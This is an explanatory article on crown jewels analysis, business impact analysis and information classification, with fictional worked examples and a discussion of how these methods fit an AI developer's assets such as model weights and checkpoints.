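# Crown jewels analysis and information classification, and how well they work for AI developers

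## Two questions about an asset: who depends on it, and who must not have it

Organisations use crown jewels analysis, business impact analysis and security classification to decide which of their assets matter most and how strongly to protect them. Crown jewels analysis came from engineering for the US military, business impact analysis from planning for outages and disasters, and classification from state secrecy. Companies that train large AI models now face the same decision about assets that the inventors of these methods did not have in mind.

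Guards, background checks and locked-down computers are expensive and slow everyone's work, so an organisation that tries to protect everything to the highest standard will probably protect nothing very well. Organisations therefore need a method for choosing what to protect most. But there are different reasons for protecting an asset, and a method built around one of them can miss an asset that matters for another.

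### Assets, objectives and the aims of security

An asset is anything an organisation relies on or wants to keep from others: a device, a file, a body of knowledge, a person. In a bakery the oven is an asset, and so are the recipe book and the one baker who knows how to get the oven to light. The US Department of Defense draws the line about as widely, counting people, physical things and information, and Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, start from the department's definition. (They wrote the paper for MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government.)

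A mission objective is an outcome the organisation exists to achieve, stated so that one can tell whether it has failed. "Bread on the shelves by seven" meets this definition, but "delight our customers" is too vague for anyone to tell when it has failed. Kertzner and colleagues give equally plain examples: uninterrupted power for critical systems, heating or cooling for essential equipment, and fire suppression.

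A crown jewel is an asset whose failure or compromise can cause a mission objective to fail, even if the asset has little resale value. In an industrial plant, for example, it may well be an ordinary server that supervises the machinery.

Security specialists protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of assets. The standard US definitions appear in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies. Information loses confidentiality when someone discloses it without authority, integrity when someone alters or destroys it without authority, and availability when its users cannot access it. For example, a bank account loses confidentiality if a neighbour reads the statement, integrity if a fraudster changes the balance, and availability if the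 bank's website is down when the customer needs to pay rent.

These losses can happen separately. When the neighbour reads the statement, the balance stays correct and the website keeps running, so the customer may never find out. Someone who steals information often takes only a copy, which leaves the owner with the information but no longer as the only person who has it.

### Where the methods come from

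Crown jewels analysis (CJA) is MITRE's method of finding the assets a mission cannot do without, by tracing what the mission depends on. MITRE's *Systems Engineering Guide* (2014) places it in a tradition that goes back to the Cold War, when engineers hardened command centres against nuclear attack, built alternate ones and added spare communications links so that the military could keep working after damage. The same thinking was later applied to cyber attack, which had become the main worry. According to the guide, which cites the Maginot Line, strategies that concentrate entirely on keeping the adversary out are "usually doomed to fail". It is more prudent to assume that a capable intruder will get in and that the organisation must carry on with its mission anyway. Nobody can afford to build every component to withstand every attack, so CJA is meant to identify the ones that have to survive.

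Business impact analysis (BIA) comes from continuity planning, which aims to keep an organisation running through a flood or a computer failure. A planner takes a function, such as payroll, and estimates the harm if it stops for an hour, a day or a week. BIA has traditionally dealt with outages, which are losses of availability, as NIST (2022) explained when it released new guidance on the method. The new guidance extends the analysis to confidentiality and integrity, and NIST judged that planners could make the extension easily. That may be optimistic for confidentiality. Planners can estimate the harm from an outage by its duration, because the harm tends to grow each hour until the outage ends, but they have no such measure for a leak, which is permanent.

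Information classification comes from governments, which attach a level such as Secret to a piece of information to fix how people must handle it. In the United States, the president sets most of the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a December 2010 briefing for Congress, lists a series of executive orders beginning with Franklin Roosevelt's in March 1940. An order typically sets out who may classify information, what levels exist, who may see the material and how it is declassified. The purpose is to stop individuals or foreign nations from obtaining government information and using it to harm national security.

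The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of US government classification at $8.8 billion for the 2009 fiscal year. This figure rests on the agencies' own unaudited estimates and leaves out the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. It also does not show how much security the money bought.

### Criticality and sensitivity

CJA and the traditional BIA start from an asset's criticality, meaning how much the organisation needs it, while classification starts from its sensitivity, meaning what an outsider could do with it. Much of the confusion about "important" assets comes from conflating the two.

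Criticality is how much the organisation's own work depends on an asset. NIST's glossary includes a similar definition, the degree to which an organisation depends on information or a system for the success of a mission or business function. Sensitivity is how much harm follows if someone else obtains the asset. An organisation can judge criticality by imagining that the asset has vanished or stopped working properly, without any outsider gaining from it. To judge sensitivity, it can imagine that it still has the asset in perfect order, but a rival or an enemy has an exact copy.

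Sources define *sensitivity* differently. NIST's glossary entry describes it as the importance an owner assigns to information in order to mark its need for protection, which is broad enough to include criticality. An older US guideline on office automation, quoted on the IT Law Wiki's *Sensitivity level* page, supports the narrower sense by tying the level partly to the harm that exposure to an unauthorised user can cause. The narrower sense is more useful because a word that covers every reason for protecting something doesn't distinguish between those reasons.

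And they do come apart. Consider the electricity supply of a military base. Without it the base's work stops, so the supply is highly critical, but the fact that a base runs on electricity is no secret. NIST works through almost this case. The managers of a power plant that serves a large military installation rate the live sensor readings in their control system, and they find no potential harm from disclosure but high potential harm if the readings are wrong or missing. (The managers do raise the confidentiality rating of the control system as a whole from low to moderate, because details of how the system works could be of some use to an attacker. Even here secrecy is not quite worthless.)

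The name of a covert agent is the opposite case. Exposure could get the agent killed, and Congress has made it a crime to disclose such identities. The Congressional Research Service lists that statute among the few classification rules that are laws rather than presidential orders. The agent's work may matter enormously, but no system needs the name in order to run, so no radio, computer or office would stop working if it disappeared from a file.

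The distinction matters because the remedies for the two problems can conflict. Organisations usually protect a critical asset by having a spare, such as a second generator, a backup copy, or a colleague who knows the same procedure. For a sensitive asset, they usually limit the number of copies and the number of people who know about it. Each backup of a secret file makes its loss less likely but gives a thief another place to find it. An organisation that has only ranked its assets by "importance" cannot tell which remedy it needs.

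CJA borrows features from RiskMAP, an earlier MITRE method that at first considered only integrity and availability and combined them in a single score. Watters, Morrissey and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Risk-to-Mission Assessment Process (RiskMAP)* that the industrial control system operators they worked with had named those two as the paramount concerns. A single score works as long as losing integrity and losing availability matter about equally, but it fails once confidentiality is included. Their example is the details of a product launch before the announcement, which have a high need for confidentiality but only a medium need for integrity and availability. The researchers therefore rated each asset separately on all three, which required users to enter more data.

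Confidentiality played no explicit part in the studies, yet several of the operators were so anxious about it that they did not want anyone to know they were working with MITRE. Watters and colleagues also looked at roughly two dozen other methods and tools for managing risk, and found that about half dealt with confidentiality, either explicitly or as an implied part of something broader. The survey was quick, relied on public descriptions and is now old, so the proportion should not carry much weight, but it suggests that leaving out confidentiality was common.

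Ratings from the two works show how little one column predicts another:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information on a web server | Not applicable | Moderate | Moderate | NIST |
| Power-plant sensor readings | Not applicable | High | High | NIST |
| Sensitive police investigation files | High | Moderate | Moderate | NIST |
| Details of an unannounced product launch | High | Medium | Medium | Watters and colleagues |

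Sensitivity corresponds to the confidentiality column. Criticality mostly concerns the integrity and availability columns, because a mission can fail when an asset gives wrong results as well as when it stops working.

The US Defense Department has gone further and given each question its own analysis. Reed and Popick (2013) describe both in *Systems Engineering Requirements Analysis and Trade-off for Trusted Systems and Networks*, a training presentation for the department's engineers. In the first, summed up as "Keep secret stuff in", technologists and systems engineers look for technology that gives US forces an advantage which would shrink if an adversary obtained it. They protect it with measures such as classification, export controls and tamper-resistant devices. In the second, "Keep malicious stuff out", systems engineers and logisticians use a criticality analysis to find the components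 a mission depends on. The safeguards include supply-chain checks and defences against counterfeit parts. The results of both analyses go into one protection plan for the programme.

The department calls the secret technology "critical program information", although under the definitions above it is sensitive. Because "critical" in a security document can mean either, it helps to check which one the writers meant.

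### What an AI developer has to protect

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes modern AI as largely a product of computing power, data and algorithms. An AI developer's main assets are these inputs and what it produces by combining them.

The combining is called training. A model begins as a very large set of numbers that do nothing useful. A program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The resulting numbers are the model weights. For security purposes, the weights are the model, because anyone who has them and suitable computers can run it. During a long training run, the program also saves copies of the weights, partly so that a crash does not wipe out the work.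 These copies are called checkpoints, as are copies saved after training ends.

Training code is the software that carries all this out. The data include the text, images and other examples the model learns from. The computing clusters are buildings full of specialised chips, wired together to work on one model, with the power and cooling to run them.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, for example by reaching the same performance with less computation. It may appear in the code, but it also exists in documents, messages between colleagues and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat insights as a separate class of asset, since a developer can gather its weights on secured servers but has no comparable way to gather what its staff know. They acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, because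 someone who obtains the weights may be able to work out some of the ideas behind them.

An asset is critical if the company depends on it, and sensitive if others must not have it. A computing cluster is critical because training stops without it, though its existence is hardly a secret. The weights of a model that customers use every day are both critical and sensitive. A checkpoint of a capable model that the company no longer offers is mainly sensitive, since no current service may depend on it but a thief could still run it. An analyst who asked only what the company needs to operate might leave that checkpoint off the list of crown jewels.

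The phrase "crown jewels" can hide the difference between these two questions. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that organisations might not be able to rely on protecting just a few crown jewels, they mean the most valuable secrets, as people in business usually do. MITRE defines crown jewels as the assets whose failure would stop the mission. A company could carefully compile both lists and find that they only partly overlap.

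AI developers are unusual because their main assets include very large files that a thief can copy without removing the original. Training constantly produces new files of this kind. Developers also have research ideas short enough to say aloud.

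## Tracing a mission down to the assets it depends on

Organisations often don't know what their work depends on. A plant's operators may know that a server is vital, and the security architect may know the same of a firewall. But an asset that serves several departments can matter more than anyone in a single department realises. CJA collects this knowledge in one map, from the mission's objectives down to individual devices. Analysts then use the map to work out what would happen if a device failed.

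### Interviews and the four tiers

*Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (Carter and Kertzner, 2023) divides the work into four phases. In the first, the analysts tour the site, gather network diagrams and inventories, send out a questionnaire to fill the gaps and draw a preliminary map. In the second, they check the map with the organisation's own experts. In the third, they revise it and hold a workshop to score it, and in the fourth they brief the executives. Most of the questions in the questionnaire are mundane, such as how contractors maintain the equipment and whether anyone tests software patches before installing them.

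Different people know different parts of the map. According to MITRE's guide, senior leaders supply the objectives and their priorities, managers identify the tasks each objective needs, operators identify the information those tasks need, and technical staff identify the machines that hold and carry that information. An executive probably can't name the server that stores the circuit-breaker settings, and the engineer who can may not know whether billing or fast repairs matters more to the company.

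The top tier of the map holds the mission objectives, typically three to six. An organisation may first have to reword its existing goals to make them more specific. For example, Oil & Gas Journal's *Final institute report refines, forecasts cyber-security issues* (2009) lists goals that nearly all the companies in one research project shared, including financial stability, reliability and preparedness, which are all too vague to use unchanged.

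Below the objectives come operational tasks, the activities that achieve them, such as monitoring the grid or maintaining equipment. MITRE's guide warns against listing only the tasks on the direct path to the objective, since security and logistics work also keeps a mission going. The third tier holds system functions, which are what the machines do so that people can perform the tasks: polling devices for readings, say, or opening a breaker remotely. It includes dull services that everything else relies on, like keeping clocks in step and checking passwords. At the bottom are the assets themselves, which can be as clever as a control server or as simple as a power cable. (The guide, which is older, has "information assets" in the third tier where MITRE's later papers have functions.)

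### Scoring the links

The experts judge each link in the map by completing a sentence: if this item fails or degrades, the impact on the item it supports is such-and-such. Kertzner and colleagues use an impact scale from the US Defense Department's acquisition guidebook:

| Level | Impact | In short |
|---|---|---|
| I | Total mission failure | Failure |
| II | Significant degradation | Degradation |
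| III | Partial capability loss | Workaround |
| IV | Negligible or no loss | Nominal |

The analysts are mainly looking for assets that can cause a Level I impact, though they also record those that can cause Level II.

Three older techniques help turn these judgements into rankings. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) sets priorities among the objectives. Most people can't say offhand what percentage of the mission each objective is worth, so they compare objectives two at a time, and a calculation converts the comparisons into weights.

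Quality Function Deployment (QFD) comes from manufacturing, where designers use it to translate what customers want into engineering choices. In CJA, analysts use it to pass the weights down the map from one tier to the next. The first grid lists objectives along one side and tasks along the other, and each cell records how strongly an objective depends on a task. Further grids do the same for the tiers below.

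Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. Engineers list the ways a part can fail and follow each failure upwards to see what it stops.

### An electricity utility in numbers

The following utility is fictional and so are its numbers, because Kertzner and colleagues leave MITRE's full scoring method to an internal technical report. The arithmetic follows the rule that Watters and colleagues published for RiskMAP, the predecessor method:

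*score of an item = sum of (score of each item it supports × strength of that dependence)*

The utility has three objectives: to supply every customer without interruption, to restore power within two hours of a fault, and to send correct bills each month. On RiskMAP's comparison scale, 1 means equally important, 2 slightly more important, 4 significantly more and 8 far more. The utility's leaders rate supply at 2 against restoration and 4 against billing. This makes the objectives worth 4, 2 and 1 points. (AHP would express them as 57%, 29% and 14%, but only the ratios affect the ranking.)

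The example rates the strength of each dependence as 1 for failure, 0.7 for degradation, 0.3 for a workaround and 0 for a negligible loss. These values are close to the typical scores of 95, 70, 30 and 0 out of 100 that Watters and colleagues suggest in their scoring tables.

| Tier | Item | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Switch circuits | 1 × 4 (supply) + 1 × 2 (restoration) | 6.0 |
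| Task | Monitor the grid | 0.7 × 4 (supply) + 1 × 2 (restoration) | 4.8 |
| Task | Read customers' meters | 0.3 × 2 (restoration) + 1 × 1 (billing) | 1.6 |
| Function | Send switching commands | 0.7 × 6.0 (switching) | 4.2 |
| Function | Collect substation readings | 0.3 × 6.0 (switching) + 1 × 4.8 (monitoring) | 6.6 |
| Function | Collect meter readings | 1 × 1.6 (meters) | 1.6 |
| Asset | Radio network | 1 × 4.2 (commands) + 1 × 6.6 (substation readings) | 10.8 |
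| Asset | Gateway to the office network | 0.7 × 6.6 (substation readings) + 1 × 1.6 (meter readings) | 6.2 |
| Asset | Main control server | 0.3 × 4.2 (commands) + 0.3 × 6.6 (substation readings) | 3.2 |
| Asset | Meter database | 1 × 1.6 (meter readings) | 1.6 |
| Asset | Backup control server | 0 × 4.2 (commands) + 0 × 6.6 (substation readings) | 0 |

Remote commands get a strength of only 0.7 because crews can drive out and throw the switches by hand, though slowly. Meters help a little with restoration by showing which streets have lost power, but customers will phone to report outages anyway. The main control server gets 0.3 because the backup takes over when it fails. The backup gets 0 because its failure has no effect while the main server is running.

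The radio network scores highest, which the utility might not have expected if it thinks of its control room as its most important asset. Each tier adds up the scores above it, so scores tend to grow further down the map and are meaningful only relative to others in the same tier.

### Simulating a failure

CJA also includes mission impact analysis, which shows what a particular failure would do, as the ranking does not. Analysts mark one or more assets as failed and follow the completed sentences upwards, towards the mission. Software can automate the tracing.

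Suppose the utility's radio network fails. The utility can no longer send commands or collect substation readings, so switching degrades and monitoring fails. Under the rule in MITRE's guide, a degraded item has the same effect on whatever depends on it as a failed one, so the supply objective and restoration both fail. This forecast is pessimistic, since hand switching would probably keep most customers supplied for a while, but it helps the utility identify which assets to examine.

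If the meter database fails, the utility can't read meters and the billing objective fails. The database is therefore a crown jewel by definition, even though it ranks near the bottom. It scores low only because the leaders care less about billing. They may be content with that, but they should know that they are accepting the loss of an objective.

Failures can also combine. If only the main control server fails, the backup takes over and nothing further up the map is affected. If both fail, the effect is the same as losing the radio network. The individual sentences don't cover this case because the experts judged each server on the assumption that the other was working, so someone has to add a rule for the pair. Kertzner and colleagues consider it important to be able to simulate several failures at once, and redundant equipment is a good reason to do so.

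### When the ranking holds

In 2009, Watters and colleagues looked for the conditions under which RiskMAP's calculation would keep items in the right order. More and more users were relying on its bar charts to make decisions.

RiskMAP weights objectives using a modified form of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). In ordinary AHP, users compare every pair of objectives and can contradict themselves. In RiskMAP, they compare only the first objective with each of the others, and the software calculates the remaining ratios. If supply is worth twice as much as restoration and four times as much as billing, restoration must be worth twice as much as billing. Adding more objectives doesn't change the ratio between any two already on the list.

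On a published AHP example about estimating the relative areas of five shapes, the shortcut's average error was 0.0034, compared with 0.0052 for the original solution, which uses a mathematical correction for inconsistent answers. The error disappeared when the inputs were exact ratios, which suggests that the calculation adds no error of its own, but a single geometry problem is weak evidence that the shortcut is more accurate. Because the shortcut prevents users from giving contradictory answers, RiskMAP can also miss signs that they are unsure of their priorities.

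The researchers had more trouble with the lower tiers. They invented an organisation with two objectives, where every dependence is equally strong and the first objective has four times the priority of the second. The first objective rests on a single chain of task, information and network node. The second needs ten tasks, each with its own chain. When the ten chains end in separate nodes, the first objective's node scores four times as much as each of the others, as it should. But when they all end in one shared node, that node scores 2.5 times as much as the first objective's node. The ten lower-priority paths together outweigh the one high-priority path, even though each node is indispensable to its objective.

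In these tests, the ranking followed the leaders' priorities while each node had a single path above it, and stopped following them when enough paths converged. Paths converge in almost any real organisation. Watters and colleagues say that whether the resulting order is an error depends on what the user wants to show. Adding up the paths shows how broadly the organisation relies on an asset. To find assets whose loss could by itself make an objective fail, they suggest keeping only the largest product at each step, and they recommend this for finding crown jewels quickly. In the fictional utility, the main control server ranks above the meter database (3.2 to 1.6) when the paths are added up, but below it (0.84 to 1) when only the largest product counts. Users should discuss early on which version they want, and state it with the results.

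Analysts can also keep a separate score for each objective. The meter database then scores 0 for supply, 0.3 for restoration and 1 for billing, whereas a single combined score could make it look like a minor asset that helps a little with everything. The researchers assumed that the objectives are independent and left dependent ones to future work. That assumption is shaky for the utility, because keeping customers supplied depends partly on how well it restores power.

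Users also read too much into the charts. They took a bar ten times as tall to mean an asset ten times as important, which the method was not meant to show.

### Adding confidentiality

RiskMAP neglected confidentiality because Kertzner, Bodeau and colleagues, in *Process Control System Security Technical Risk Assessment* (2005), wanted a method for the oil and gas industry that would avoid what they saw as a bias towards confidentiality in the methods used for office computing. An attack on a plant can do more than damage information. For example, it can push a volatile material into an unstable state. Kertzner and colleagues also observed that managers often disregarded security recommendations because they couldn't see how a flaw in a component would hurt the business. A map that traces the connection step by step is meant to solve that problem.

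The 2009 extension gives each information asset and network node three scores. To score an information asset's confidentiality, the user imagines that someone has disclosed it and judges the effect on a task:

| Effect of the disclosure on the task | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0–9 |
| Staff can work around it | 10–49 |
| The task degrades | 50–89 |
| The task becomes impossible | 90–100 |

In the unannounced product example, the task is a surprise launch. The launch details score 100 for confidentiality, because an early leak permanently destroys the opportunity. They score 70 for both integrity and availability, because errors would mean rework and missing details would slow the preparations. The confidentiality score applies even if nobody ever discovers the leak. Communication links need scores, as machines do, because information can leak in transit. Encryption counts as a workaround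 and lowers the score of the machine or link it covers.

The extension still measures harm by its effect on the organisation's own tasks, which is a serious limitation when assessing sensitivity. If a rival copies a design and every task carries on as before, the design scores close to zero. To capture that harm, the organisation has to include secrecy in its objectives, for example "no competitor obtains the design before launch". An AI developer would need a similar objective for its map to show any harm from stolen model weights.

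The extension did not get past a demonstration of the concept. The sensitivity analysis raised so many basic questions that the team moved its effort there and stopped developing the three-score software.

### The refinery and other uses

The best-known application in industry is to an oil refinery. Kertzner and colleagues report that analysts used CJA to determine which systems the refinery relied on to acquire crude oil, and identified those most critical to keeping it running. They cite a March 2008 report from the project that developed RiskMAP, so the analysts probably used the older method or something close to it. They describe the case in only two sentences, and don't name the systems or say whether the refinery changed anything as a result.

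Watters and colleagues report that MITRE applied RiskMAP to large and small cases in oil and gas and to other cases in government. They say users regularly spotted mistakes in their own inputs when they saw the priorities in a bar chart, and that the information on overall importance was adequate in several field trials.

These accounts are evidence that organisations can carry out the method and find it useful. They are weaker evidence that the method identifies the right assets, because nobody in them compared the results with the list an experienced plant manager would have written unaided, or with what happened in a later attack. The extra effort may not always be worthwhile, either. MITRE's guide says that an organisation with a clear mission and a modest number of tasks may find its crown jewels obvious, and recommends dependency maps for those with many objectives or overlapping dependencies.

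### From crown jewels to attacks

A list of crown jewels doesn't show how an attacker might reach them, so MITRE uses a second method to work that out. *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA)* (Wynn, 2014) describes it. Analysts model the system, search a catalogue of known attack techniques for those that could plausibly work, and rank them by risk. The catalogue also links attacks to countermeasures, which the analysts rank by usefulness relative to cost. In one of Wynn's examples, a countermeasure earns 3 points for each attack it prevents and 2 for each it softens, so one that prevents one attack and softens another scores 5.

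A TARA assessment uses the results of a CJA in two ways. The crown jewels become key elements of the system model, which analysts use to guide their search for attacks, and the mission impacts feed into the risk scores. Without a CJA, the analysts have to rate impact in general terms, as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They might then rate an attack that takes down the utility's radio network much like one that takes down its meter database, since both are losses of availability. By 2014, MITRE had carried out more than a dozen TARA assessments for US Air Force, Navy and Army programmes.

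MITRE's guide recommends assessing other assets along with the crown jewels, especially any whose compromise would give an attacker a path to a crown jewel. During the CJA itself, analysts should consider crown jewel status for anything that protects a crown jewel, enables it to work or has direct access to it. For example, the maintenance laptop that engineers plug into the utility's control servers belongs on the list of candidates, even if it supports no task of its own.

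### How the map goes wrong

Kertzner and colleagues warn that often no single person or department fully understands what depends on an asset. A map can therefore look complete while leaving out what its contributors didn't know. One sign of a gap is a shared service, such as the login system, that appears under a single task when half the organisation uses it. Another is an inventory that nobody trusts. Interviewing people at every level helps, and so does the second round, in which experts check the draft.

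Carter and Kertzner point out that people who have run a system for years may have entrenched and mistaken ideas about what is critical. The workshop therefore asks them to judge one link at a time rather than say how important a server is, which makes it harder to steer the result, deliberately or by accident. They then discuss their differences until they agree, though the most senior person's view may prevail. It would be sensible to have everyone write down a score before the discussion starts.

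The scores look more precise than they are. "Degradation" scores 0.7 and "workaround" 0.3, but nobody has measured degradation to be about 2.3 times worse. *On the Sensitivity of Cyber Assessment Methodologies* (Rowe, Miniter and Norman, 2019) discusses this problem in a family of MITRE methods that includes CJA. For a workaround that uses a spare already in place, the 2009 confidentiality table lists a suggested score of 10 points, well below the typical 30. If the utility's analysts apply the same figure to the main control server, changing its strengths from 0.3 to 0.1, its score drops from 3.2 to 1.1 and it falls below the meter database. The radio network and the gateway keep the top two places, so the utility can have some confidence in those, but it shouldn't base a budget on the order of the next two.

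Rowe and colleagues propose a more systematic version of this test. Each expert attaches a label to each answer, such as "certain", "could be one higher" or "could be one either way". A program then draws random scores that fit the labels and ranks the assets again, many times over. Assets that stay near the top are safer priorities than those whose rank changes a lot. The analysts can also vary the weights and the spacing between the levels.

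Rowe and colleagues demonstrate their test on a different MITRE method, which rates attacks by dividing total impact by total difficulty. One attack scores 1.625, but the simulated scores run from 1.22 to 2.60 when the expert is unsure of most answers, and from 1.13 to 1.86 when the answers are firmer. The researchers acknowledge that many social scientists object to averaging such scores at all. They also set aside whether the formula represents the system faithfully, so a ranking could pass their test and still be wrong.

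Backups can distort a map in two opposite ways. If the experts forget that the control server has a backup, they will rate the server as indispensable, and the utility may spend money on a danger it has already dealt with. If they remember, both servers will rank lower. The backup, with a score of zero, may then get the weakest protection, although the main server's low score depends on it. A duplicated machine that scores the same as one with no spare, or a low-ranked spare whose security nobody has checked, may be a sign of these errors. The analysts should note which workaround each low score relies on, simulate the loss of both machines together, and ask whether one attack could disable both. If the two servers have the same software and administrator password, the backup helps when a burst pipe destroys the main server, but it offers little protection against an intruder, who can use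 the same flaw or password on both.

Finally, the map doesn't show how an asset's importance changes over time. The utility's meter database matters most when bills are due, and a short outage may do no harm where a long one would. Business impact analysis deals with the harm from an outage over time. In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*, Musman, Temin and colleagues criticise the US Defense Department for labelling systems as mission critical and then treating them as always critical. They describe a commander who must choose a weapon while a network attack blocks the data on airborne weapons. A model that included timing could show that waiting ten minutes won't reduce the chance of success. The commander should then wait for the data if engineers can clear the attack within another ten minutes, and otherwise go ahead with ground-based weapons.

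Musman and colleagues therefore model the mission as a timed process, which can include switching to backups, and run the model with and without the attack to compare the outcomes. This lets them answer questions that they couldn't answer with a dependency map, but it requires timing details that organisations rarely write down. They also had to alter the model by hand for each attack and run it repeatedly, which they considered unacceptable for live use. MITRE's guide suggests this kind of model when failures have complex ripple effects or operations overlap in time.

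An accurate map can also go out of date when an organisation replaces equipment, its leaders change their priorities, or a new system goes into service without anyone adding it. MITRE's guide shows CJA repeated early in development, when it can still shape the requirements, again when the basic design is settled, and once more in operation, when it can help staff plan how to keep operating during an attack. Musman and colleagues add that even when an organisation has made such a map, the staff who handle incidents don't get to use it. Later MITRE tools that Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo (2016) describe may help, since they link missions, data flows and computer assets in one dependency map and use it to predict the effects of a failure. Between full reviews, staff can do a quick check by asking whether they could have used the map to predict what the last real outage disrupted.

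## Rating the harm from a loss and drawing up a short list

The electricity utility's dependency map shows that billing fails without the meter database, but not how long the utility can go without billing. Planners can use a business impact analysis (BIA) to work out both this and how quickly the organisation has to recover.

### The cost of an outage, hour by hour

A fictional wholesaler delivers food to restaurants. Its planners first list the company's functions: taking orders, keeping food cold, planning van routes and sending invoices. For each function, they ask the staff what would happen if it stopped and what people could do by hand in the meantime.

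The sales staff expect an outage of the order system to cost about $250 an hour for the first four hours, because most restaurants will phone instead or try again later. For the next eight hours it costs about $1,000 an hour, as customers turn to other suppliers. After 12 hours the vans leave half empty and unsold food goes off, so the cost rises to $3,000 an hour. The planners add up the hours and do the same for the other functions:

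| Function | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | $1,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 | $189,000 |
| Keeping food cold | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Planning van routes | $400 | $1,200 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| Sending invoices | $0 | $0 | $200 | $600 |

The cold store is well insulated, so a failure causes no loss at first. After about six hours, all the stock, worth $40,000, spoils, and a longer failure adds no further loss.

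The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest the organisation can do without a function before the harm becomes unacceptable. The wholesaler's leaders set the limit for acceptable harm at $30,000 per incident. Order-taking reaches it at hour 19 ($9,000 by hour 12, then $3,000 an hour for seven hours). The cold store's losses jump past it at hour six. A limit in money is a useful start, but it doesn't cover every way a company can fail. Invoicing would take 150 days to reach the limit, and the company would run out of cash to pay its suppliers long before that, so the leaders set its MTD at ten days instead.

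The recovery time objective (RTO) is how soon technical staff must have the system running again. It has to be shorter than the MTD because normal work resumes some time after the system does. The wholesaler's clerks need about five hours to type in the orders that came by phone and check them against the stock. The RTO for the order system is therefore 19 − 5 = 14 hours.

The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing, measured in time. The company takes about 20 orders an hour, and its clerks could reconstruct about 40 lost ones by ringing customers before the drivers load the vans. That gives an RPO of two hours, so the company must copy its order data at least every two hours. If it made one backup a day at midnight, a crash at 11pm would wipe out about 460 orders, and the drivers would have little idea where to go even if the technicians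 had the system running again within minutes.

US federal agencies plan for outages in the same way. According to NIST, its revised contingency planning guide (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) and relates it to the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective. The guide also includes a template for a business impact analysis (BIA).

Planners can use the figures to compare remedies. Suppose a standby server would take over within an hour and cost the wholesaler $20,000 a year, while restoring backups to a rented machine would take eight hours and cost $3,000 a year. Once the five hours of catching up are included, an outage would last six hours and cost $3,000 with the standby server, or last 13 hours and cost $12,000 with the rented machine. The standby server saves $9,000 per outage for an extra $17,000 a year, so it pays for itself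 only if the system fails at least about twice a year. Planners estimate how often that will happen in the risk analysis, which follows the BIA.

The harm also depends on when the loss happens. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) advises planners to assume the worst case, such as an online shop going down on its busiest day of the year. If the wholesaler's hourly costs double in the week before Christmas, the MTD for orders drops from 19 hours to 14 and the RTO from 14 to nine. The rented machine would still be ready in time, but with only an hour to spare.

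### Adding secrecy and correctness

Quinn and colleagues' paper is the current version of the NIST guidance that extended BIA to confidentiality and integrity in 2022. (The 2025 update made only editorial changes.) One of their reasons for the extension is that attackers combine different kinds of harm. A criminal may encrypt a company's files so that nobody can use them, and also threaten to publish them unless the company pays. A plan that deals only with outages doesn't cover the threat to publish.

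The organisation's leaders first name the products and business processes it can't do without, and the assets that support them. Each asset inherits the priority of whatever it supports. The leaders also state their risk appetite, the broad amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of the mission. Managers turn this into risk tolerances, which are limits on how far performance may vary. The wholesaler's leaders might accept some late deliveries to keep costs down, but no avoidable risk of making a diner ill. Its managers could then set tolerances of at most 2% of deliveries late in any month and no known errors in the allergen records.

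The person responsible for each system then judges what would happen if it lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and records the answer in a BIA register. Quinn and colleagues suggest considering the effects on the mission, finances and reputation. They also want owners to include partial losses, such as an order system that still works for the clerks but not for customers on the website. The wholesaler's entry for its order system might look like this:

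| If the data are | What could happen | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Restaurants buy elsewhere | $30,000 by hour 19 |
| Wrong | A dish goes out without an allergen warning | Serious injury, lawsuits, loss of trust |
| Disclosed | A rival sees what each restaurant pays and undercuts it | Customers lost over the following year |

The results feed into a separate document, the risk register. Each entry describes something that could go wrong, naming the asset, the threat, the weakness that makes the threat possible and the consequence. For example, a former employee might use a login that nobody cancelled to copy the order database and take it to a rival. Risk managers estimate how likely this is and choose a response. They then combine the registers from across the organisation so that leaders can see the total risk and either order more protection or change how much risk they are willing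 to accept.

Quinn and colleagues link criticality to a loss of availability, and sensitivity to a loss of integrity or confidentiality. They would therefore count the missing allergen warning under sensitivity, even though no outsider has learned anything. Keeping separate ratings for availability, integrity and confidentiality in the register avoids arguments about what the two words cover.

Quinn and colleagues also say that consistency usually matters more than exact precision, because later rounds can correct the figures. That is reasonable for outages, since after two or three the wholesaler will know roughly what an hour of downtime costs. But leaks are rarer, and the victim may not notice them, so an estimate of their cost could stay wrong for years.

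### The highest rating wins

Most organisations don't have dollar figures for everything, so they use a scale. NIST's 2004 standard for categorising federal information, known as FIPS 199, has three levels. A loss rates low if its adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Roughly speaking, after a moderate loss an agency can still perform its main functions, though much less well. After a high one, it can't perform one or more of them at all, or people could die.

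A computer system usually holds several kinds of information, and the standard has a simple rule for combining them. For confidentiality, integrity and availability in turn, the system gets the highest rating of anything on it. People in the field call this the high-water mark. Applied to the wholesaler's order system, it works as follows:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
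|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and stock levels | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prices agreed with each restaurant | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Allergen records | Not applicable | High | Moderate |
| Staff rota | Low | Low | Low |
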